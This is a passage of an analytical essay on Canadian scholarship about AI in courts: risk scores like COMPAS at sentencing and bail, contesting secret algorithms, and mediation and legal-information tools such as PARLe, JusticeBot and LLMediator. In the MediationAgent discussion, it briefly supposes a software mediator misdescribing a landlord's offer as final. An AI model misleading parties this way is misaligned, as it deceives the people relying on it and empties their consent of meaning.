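The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as the determining factor in a sentence. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must include a warning that the formula is secret and that studies have cast doubt on how the tool classifies minority offenders.

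Benyekhlef and Lefebvre doubt that a judge can see a high score without being affected by it. That may be too pessimistic, since many American judges seem to largely ignore the scores. The harder problem is that a judge can comply with *Loomis* by listing other reasons for the sentence, and nobody, perhaps not even the judge, can tell whether it would have been shorter without the score.

### The sentencing paradox

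A defendant who is young, poor, badly educated or mentally ill may be more likely to reoffend, but the same facts can make that person less to blame. Canadian law requires a sentence to be proportionate to the gravity of the offence and the offender's responsibility, so these facts may call for a shorter sentence even though a risk tool counts them against the defendant. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre call this "camouflage technologique", because the score hides the fact that mitigating factors have become aggravating ones.

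A 19-year-old can be both less culpable and more likely to reoffend. A judge may take time off the sentence for youth and then add some back for a high score, unaware that youth is a large part of why the score is high. A judge who could see the factors and their weights could avoid this mistake.

Judges in Virginia seem to have noticed the conflict. Stevenson and Doleac's study of the state's sentencing tool reports that judges systematically gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high predicted risk. The researchers connect this with the long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor. The finding is encouraging for anyone who shares Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's worry, but age is an unusually easy factor to spot. A judge might not realise that an address or a patchy work history had raised the score.

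### What a fair hearing requires

Canadian criminal courts must give reasons that the parties can understand and an appeal court can review. The Supreme Court set out this duty in *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), after a trial judge had convicted a man of possessing stolen windows with little more than a statement that he was guilty. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre argue that an opaque tool threatens this duty, because readers cannot tell how the tool arrived at its prediction or how far the prediction influenced the judge. Lang (2021) makes a similar argument about administrative decisions, where people may not get the reasons the law entitles them to.

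But reasons come after the decision, and Benyekhlef and Lefebvre want the defence to be able to challenge the tool beforehand. They call for a right to an intelligible explanation of how it works, a right of access to its source code, and a hearing in which the parties can dispute its parameters, including the choice and weight of factors. Garapon and Lassègue, on whom they rely here, compare a secret algorithm to an ancient oracle.

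The Supreme Court had already required something like this for prisoners. In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), the Correctional Service had moved several men to higher security after a computerised reassessment without telling them how the program weighted the factors. The Court held that this had unlawfully deprived them of liberty. These prisoners were entitled to know the weights, whereas Loomis could only check his inputs.

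Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a good record, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. Defendants in Canada might find mistakes too, since lawyers there have long complained that the national criminal-records database is out of date.

Secrecy has some legal protection in Canada. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico restricts governments from demanding source code as a condition of importing software, though a court or regulator can obtain it for a specific investigation. Cofone (2021), in *AI and Judicial Decision-Making*, connects opacity with the role of private interests at trial. In *Aithaqi c. R.* (2020), a Quebec forensic laboratory cited intellectual property when it resisted handing over its full validation study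 of a DNA program. The accused had to show that the study was likely to be relevant. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre concede that this is not a heavy burden. But they find it strange to place that burden on someone who may not understand the technology well enough to know where to begin, and whose request a judge might dismiss as a fishing expedition.

### Contesting a score at bail

Even a strong right to contest a score may be of little use to someone in jail. A challenge could require an expert, documents from the vendor and an adjournment, while the accused stays in custody. If the prosecutor offers release with a strict curfew in the meantime, many people will accept it. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre fear that risk tools would make bail more of a private negotiation and weaken the Charter right to reasonable bail. Bail courts can also accept any evidence they consider "credible or trustworthy", so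 a score may be admitted more easily there than at trial.

Breaching a bail condition is a crime in Canada, even when the conduct would otherwise be legal, such as staying out late. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment counts earlier failures on conditional release, so a person who accepts a curfew to be released and then breaks it may receive a higher risk score next time.

All this is a forecast based on how hurried bail hearings already are. A low score could equally help an accused person argue for release without conditions, in which case the defence would not want to contest it.

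### Biased judges, open code and testing

Human judges are also biased, and nobody can directly inspect how they reach their decisions. A defendant who suspects that a judge is harsher on Indigenous people must overcome a strong legal presumption of impartiality, which is hard to do with evidence from one case. A tool is in some ways easier to examine, because a researcher can run it on thousands of old files and change one fact at a time. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre accept that judges are fallible, but they do not compare how biased judges and tools are. Their argument therefore better supports placing conditions on the use of scores than the claim that judges are fairer without them.

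A scoring tool carries a special danger because the same mistake can affect every court that uses it. A defendant can appeal a judge's reasoning, but an appeal court that cannot see the tool's weights may leave the mistake in place.

Publishing the code would have helped Rodríguez, and it would help a judge avoid counting youth twice, but it would have helped Ewert much less. ProPublica found its disparities without the code, by matching scores with criminal records. For complaints about discrimination, data on scores and outcomes by group is usually more useful than source code.

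Independent testers could collect that data, though they may struggle to keep up with the software. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, studied two French tools that analyse past rulings, working with France's national testing laboratory and with both vendors as partners. The project ran from December 2020 to September 2024. By the time the report appeared, one product no longer existed and the vendor of the other was planning to replace it. A defendant scored by a new version would learn little from a certificate issued for an old one.

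Testing also cannot show which errors are worse. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre want the parties to argue about this in court, but if each bail court decided the question separately, the same score could lead to detention in one town and release in the next. A legislature could instead set the threshold for detention after a public debate, and the parties could use the hearing to challenge mistakes in the inputs or argue that the tool does not suit the accused.

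The burden of proof could also change. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 equal pay case, the European Court of Justice held that an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to prove that it did not discriminate, once a worker showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees. A similar rule for risk tools would give governments a reason to avoid secret ones. Defendants would still have to show a difference between groups, so the rule would work only if courts and prisons published the necessary figures.

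## Where assistance ends and automated judging begins

The more weight a judge may give a risk score, the more a defendant needs to contest it. Benyekhlef does not seem to have set one rule for that weight in every kind of court. But across the writings and the tools, it appears to depend on what the software does and what a person stands to lose.

| What the software does | Low-intensity dispute | Liberty at stake |
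|---|---|---|
| Informs a party | Welcome (stated) | Dangerous if it pushes an accused person towards a plea (stated) |
| Informs a judge | Acceptable if the judge can check it and depart from it (inferred) | Limited role, never the determining factor (stated) |
| Decides | Unacceptable (inferred) | Unacceptable (stated) |

Benyekhlef's preference for "augmented intelligence" suggests that a judge in a rent dispute may use software, though the worry about a herd effect suggests that this use should have conditions. It is less certain how his position applies to fully automated judging of low-intensity disputes. He called the robot judge absurd in 2022, and presumably meant to include small claims, but the detailed arguments for a human judge are mostly about punishment.

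### Risk predictions in criminal cases

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre think risk predictions should count for less at sentencing than in any other decision, and for almost nothing there. A sentence must be proportionate to what the offender has already done. A judge may also want to denounce the crime, deter others or help the offender reform. A risk score is mainly useful for another aim, keeping a dangerous person away from the public. They fear that a judge who always has a score available will come to favour that aim and forget that prison is supposed to be a last resort.

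Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's view fits ordinary sentences much better than Canada's dangerous offender proceedings, for which "almost nothing" is too strong. If prosecutors ask a court to declare someone a dangerous offender, the judge has to assess future danger and can order detention with no fixed end. The Supreme Court upheld this regime in *R. v. Lyons* (1987), which Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite on another point.

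Bail decisions already involve prediction, because a judge may detain someone who poses a "substantial likelihood" of committing an offence. A tool can estimate the chance of rearrest, but a figure of 30% doesn't show whether the arrest would be for shoplifting or assault. The judge must still decide whether 30% is substantial, whether the risk endangers the public, and whether detention is necessary or merely convenient. The law presumes release, and there is no agreed percentage at which the risk outweighs that presumption.

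A prisoner's mental illness may raise their predicted risk, but it may also be a reason to choose a less restrictive unit where treatment is available. Since 2019, the Correctional Service has had to consider systemic and historical factors affecting Indigenous people, but only where these could lower a prisoner's risk level. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre doubt that software could handle such considerations. A programmer could easily write a rule that systemic and historical factors can only lower the risk level, but deciding how much a particular history should lower it is harder.

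The Parole Board's 2021 manual illustrates how the role of actuarial estimates might be limited in practice. If an estimate differs from the parole officer's judgment, Board members must take the disagreement into account. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre worry that members will follow the estimate anyway.

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's most unusual example is the peace bond, an order that a judge can impose on someone who has not been charged with a crime. Somebody must first fear, on reasonable grounds, that this person will commit certain offences or cause certain harms. Suppose the police ran a risk tool on everyone with a long criminal record and sought orders against those with high scores. They object that nobody would have been afraid before the software produced its list, and ask what good it does to reassure the public if no person has the fear. This is a good objection to automatic screening,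 but a weaker one when someone already has some reason to worry and then sees a high score.

### The case for a human judge

In Ricoeur's account, a trial moves a conflict from violence to speech. The rules of procedure keep the parties at a distance, and a neutral third party ends the argument. For Ricoeur, that third party is also an ordinary citizen, a human being like the parties. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre infer that parties can accept the judge's authority because they recognise themselves in the judge. They also think that a forecast made before the hearing is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, since a court should find someone guilty only at the end of a fair trial.

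Their other argument is about punishment. A criminal court holds people responsible for what they did and makes them suffer for it. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre see a serious contradiction if the judge will not take responsibility for that suffering. They quote the criminologists Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar, who fear that AI would let people inflict pain without feeling any responsibility. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre also expect human judges to be more restrained because they can suffer themselves and could one day be the accused.

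They write that even if AI became more reliable than judges at predicting reoffending, sentencing would lose an indispensable human component. They would also limit the weight of predictions at peace bond hearings, however effective the tools became. They quote the American researchers Danielle Kehl, Priscilla Guo and Samuel Kessler, who ask whether it would be fair to judge people by their gender even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate. Greater accuracy would weaken some of the reasons for keeping a human judge more than others.

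The claim that software cannot make moral judgments has held up least well. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre qualified it by saying that human thought and AI "still" differed, but one of their sources described morality as encoded in yes-or-no rules. A language model can discuss mercy in ordinary words and respond to what a defendant says. Whether it feels mercy is a separate question, which a defendant cannot answer about a human judge either.

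Ricoeur's point about speech supports having a proper hearing more than having a human judge. A language model could receive both sides' arguments, question them and only then propose a result. The hope that judges will be merciful because they can suffer is a guess about psychology, and many human judges have been harsh.

Better prediction would not make a machine more like the accused, because it would still not be a fellow citizen. But this matters only as much as people care who judges them, and someone might care a great deal when facing prison but hardly at all when claiming a refund.

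Responsibility for punishment seems the strongest reason for human judges to decide sentences. The public can criticise a judge by name, and the accused can look at the person who chose the sentence. A government could appoint an official to answer for a sentencing machine, but that official would not have considered whether this person deserved this punishment. The same objection applies to a judge who signs whatever the machine proposes, so a human signature isn't enough.

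### Tools for tenants and consumers

Benyekhlef has worked for much longer on a different approach to small civil claims, online dispute resolution (ODR). Nicolas Vermeys, the Laboratory's deputy director, and Benyekhlef pointed out in *ODR and the Courts* (2012) that people settled disputes outside court long before the internet. Benyekhlef then argued in *Online Consumer Dispute Resolution* (2016) that ODR should become a first step in the court process for low-intensity disputes, which was meant to give the bodies that run ODR independence and authority.

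The Laboratory helped build such a step for consumers, a platform called PARLe. Quebec's consumer protection office launched it in November 2016, according to the ACT Project's *Actualités*. A consumer describes the problem and the remedy they want, and the merchant can reply online. The two negotiate by exchanging messages, documents and offers. If they can't agree, a human mediator joins them. If mediation fails, the consumer can go to small claims court. None of these steps requires a forecast of what a judge would do.

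JusticeBot gives people legal information before they negotiate or file a claim. In 2023, Hannes Westermann and Benyekhlef described its method as a mixture of rules and past cases. The user answers questions about the situation, and the tool responds with legal information, similar cases and possible next steps. Disputes over late rent show why it needs both rules and cases. In Quebec, a landlord can ask the housing tribunal to end a lease if the rent is more than three weeks late, and the tool can apply that rule by asking one question about dates. A landlord can also seek to end the lease of a tenant who often pays late, but only if the late payments cause the landlord serious injury. Dates alone don't establish serious injury, so the user has to compare the situation with earlier rulings.

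This example also shows a weakness in the idea of a low-intensity dispute. A tenant may lose a home over one month's unpaid rent. If courts sort disputes by the sum of money involved, they can put an eviction in the same class as a claim over a faulty toaster. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's concern about who is accountable for suffering would then apply to some tenancy cases too.

Benyekhlef has also worked on prediction with Westermann and colleagues. In *Using Factors to Predict and Analyze Landlord-Tenant Decisions* (2019), they worked on forecasting rulings from factors, the facts that tend to help one side or the other. For instance, a tenant's claim for a rent reduction might be weaker if the landlord never heard about the leak. A forecast based on such factors can lead the tenant to look for the dated email that reported it, which a percentage alone can't do. The paper's full title gives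 its purpose as increasing access to justice. This research is compatible with Benyekhlef's criticism of predictive justice as long as the forecast goes to the parties and the judge never feels bound by it.

### From information to mediation

The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *LLMediator*, a set of project plans for summer 2026, describes more ambitious tools. JusticeBot was due to get a prototype chat interface that would help people choose the right legal pathway, and a second prototype that would use generative AI to draft new branches of questions. Both would make JusticeBot harder to check. A lawyer can review a fixed set of questions once for everyone, but a chat interface could misinterpret one tenant's message and send that person down the wrong pathway, where even correct answers would not help.

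LLMediator helps human mediators and the parties. An earlier version suggested messages to calm a dispute. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), including Benyekhlef, tested language models on 50 invented disputes. The models and human annotators each chose a type of intervention and wrote the message. Evaluators who didn't know which were which rated the models' choice of intervention as good as or better than the humans' in 62% of cases, and the models' messages in 84%. These results are impressive for drafting, but they don't show how settlements would affect real parties, because the disputes were invented.

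The 2026 plan adds a module that arranges both sides' facts in a chronology, flags contradictions, requests missing documents and lists how each piece of evidence bears on a claim. This last task comes close to legal judgment. A mediator who sees a receipt listed as irrelevant may never ask about it.

Another planned tool, MediationAgent, would mediate by itself. It would talk to one party, look for common ground, draft proposals and then approach the other party, so the two might never meet. The Laboratory wanted a prototype by the end of the summer that could handle two simulated parties, and might later pilot it through an online dispute resolution provider or the bar.

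Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas, in *L'émergence et l'évolution des tribunaux virtuels au Canada* (2020), distinguished replacing the mediator or decision-maker with an algorithm from giving the people involved better information. MediationAgent clearly does the first. It would still not be automated adjudication, because a mediator cannot impose a result and either party can refuse. But a software mediator that controls what each side hears has a lot of influence. If it described a landlord's offer as final when the landlord was still willing to negotiate, the tenant's consent would mean little. The distinction Benyekhlef draws seems to allow software to replace a mediator in principle but not a judge, so the freedom to refuse is very important.

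### Plea bargains and settlements

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre are much less enthusiastic about forecasts when the recipient is an accused person. They fear that the accused will calculate whether a trial is worth the risk instead of seeking justice. Suppose software predicts a 60% chance of conviction, and the likely sentence is 24 months. The expected sentence from going to trial is then 14.4 months, so a plea offer of 10 months looks attractive even to an innocent person.

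Lawyers would settle the result in a private conversation rather than at a public trial. A judge still has to accept the plea and pass sentence, but that is a weak check because in *R. v. Anthony-Cook* (2016), the Supreme Court told judges to follow a sentence that both sides recommend unless it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute or otherwise be against the public interest. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre follow Garapon and Lassègue in arguing that a prediction then works like an order, since everyone acts as if the future had already happened.

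But JusticeBot and PARLe also encourage people to settle in private. In his 1984 essay "Against Settlement", the American legal scholar Owen Fiss called settlement the civil equivalent of plea bargaining, partly because poorer parties often have little real choice. If Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's objection applies whenever a forecast moves a case out of court, it covers some of the Laboratory's own work.

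There are good reasons to treat civil cases differently from criminal ones. The state does not hold a consumer in jail while the merchant makes an offer. People are generally free to give up a claim for money, whereas the public has an interest in knowing why the state punishes someone. Information about how a tribunal tends to rule can also reduce an imbalance between the parties, because a landlord with 200 flats already has it and a tenant usually doesn't.

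Two parts of the objection remain. A tenant with an unusual but strong case may see a discouraging forecast and accept too little. If hundreds of customers settle separately with the same dishonest merchant, a court may never describe what the merchant did. PARLe has some protection against this second problem because it is a public project. A consumer protection office can look for repeated complaints and publish what it finds, while a private platform that earns its money from merchants has less reason to do so. National Magazine's *Online resolution can help shape justice reform* describes an almost 30-year debate over whether ODR should belong to private companies or can also be a public service.

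### Translation as a test of support

In 2024, Benyekhlef did not want to leave the translation of Supreme Court judgments to software alone, even though translation seems like an easy case of support, since a translator doesn't decide who wins. The Court had never translated most of its judgments from before 1970, and software offered a cheap way to catch up.

A machine-translated judgment can influence many later cases, even though the software decides none of them. If the software turned "may" into "must", a lawyer who read only the translation could mistake a judge's discretion for a duty, and the error could mislead people in every case that relied on the translation. Asking only whether software decides cases is therefore too narrow a test. It also matters whether others will treat its output as law and whether somebody competent has checked it.

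The Canadian Judicial Council reached a similar view in its 2026 guidelines, which require judges to verify AI translations of their draft reasons. A bilingual judge can compare the translation with what they meant to write. A judge from 1930 is no longer available to do this, so a translator has to compare the old judgment with its translation line by line. Improvements in software since 2024 would reduce the number of corrections, but someone would still have to find the few important errors.

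### Sorting by task or by dispute

The Council sorts uses of AI by task, so its ban on letting AI settle questions of fact applies whether the case is about $500 or a murder. A judge who used something like LLMediator's new module to spot inconsistencies in evidence would have to verify its findings. According to Vernier, judges also may not put court documents into tools outside the court's control. Benyekhlef's distinction between assisting and deciding doesn't cover that danger, because even a tool that only summarizes a confidential file can give a company access to it.

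Bob Tarantino, a Canadian lawyer, would let software do more in some types of dispute. In *Should justice be delivered by AI?* (Policy Options, 2018), he suggested that algorithms might resolve consumer complaints and contract disputes but not criminal charges or child custody. He argued that requiring human oversight everywhere would give up some of the speed and savings that make AI useful. He pointed out that Canada already adjusts procedure to the stakes. Small claims courts relax the rules of evidence, and Ontario does not require adjudicators at its Landlord and Tenant Board to have a law degree.

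Tarantino wanted the public to help decide where to use AI. He relied on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people want to tell their side, have a neutral and trustworthy decision-maker, and be treated with respect. Software might provide some of this, and it would probably be more consistent than human judges. Tarantino's example of human inconsistency, judges who become harsher before lunch, is less convincing because later researchers found that the order of the cases in the study behind it was not random.

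Benyekhlef and Tarantino both think that small disputes need cheaper procedures. They seem to differ over what should happen when the parties fail to agree. PARLe leaves the dispute to a human judge, while Tarantino is open to an automated ruling. Asking the public is a fair way to find out whether people would trust such rulings, but satisfaction is an incomplete test of a ruling's quality. A tenant may be pleased with a quick and polite decision without knowing that it misapplied the law.

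Sorting disputes also creates a problem of class. Karen Eltis, in *Déléguer l’autorité au système ?*, warns of a two-speed system with automated justice for some and traditional justice for others. People with small claims often have little money, so poorer people would be among the first to have their cases judged automatically. A right to ask for a human judge would help, but only if using it did not cost more or add a year to the wait.
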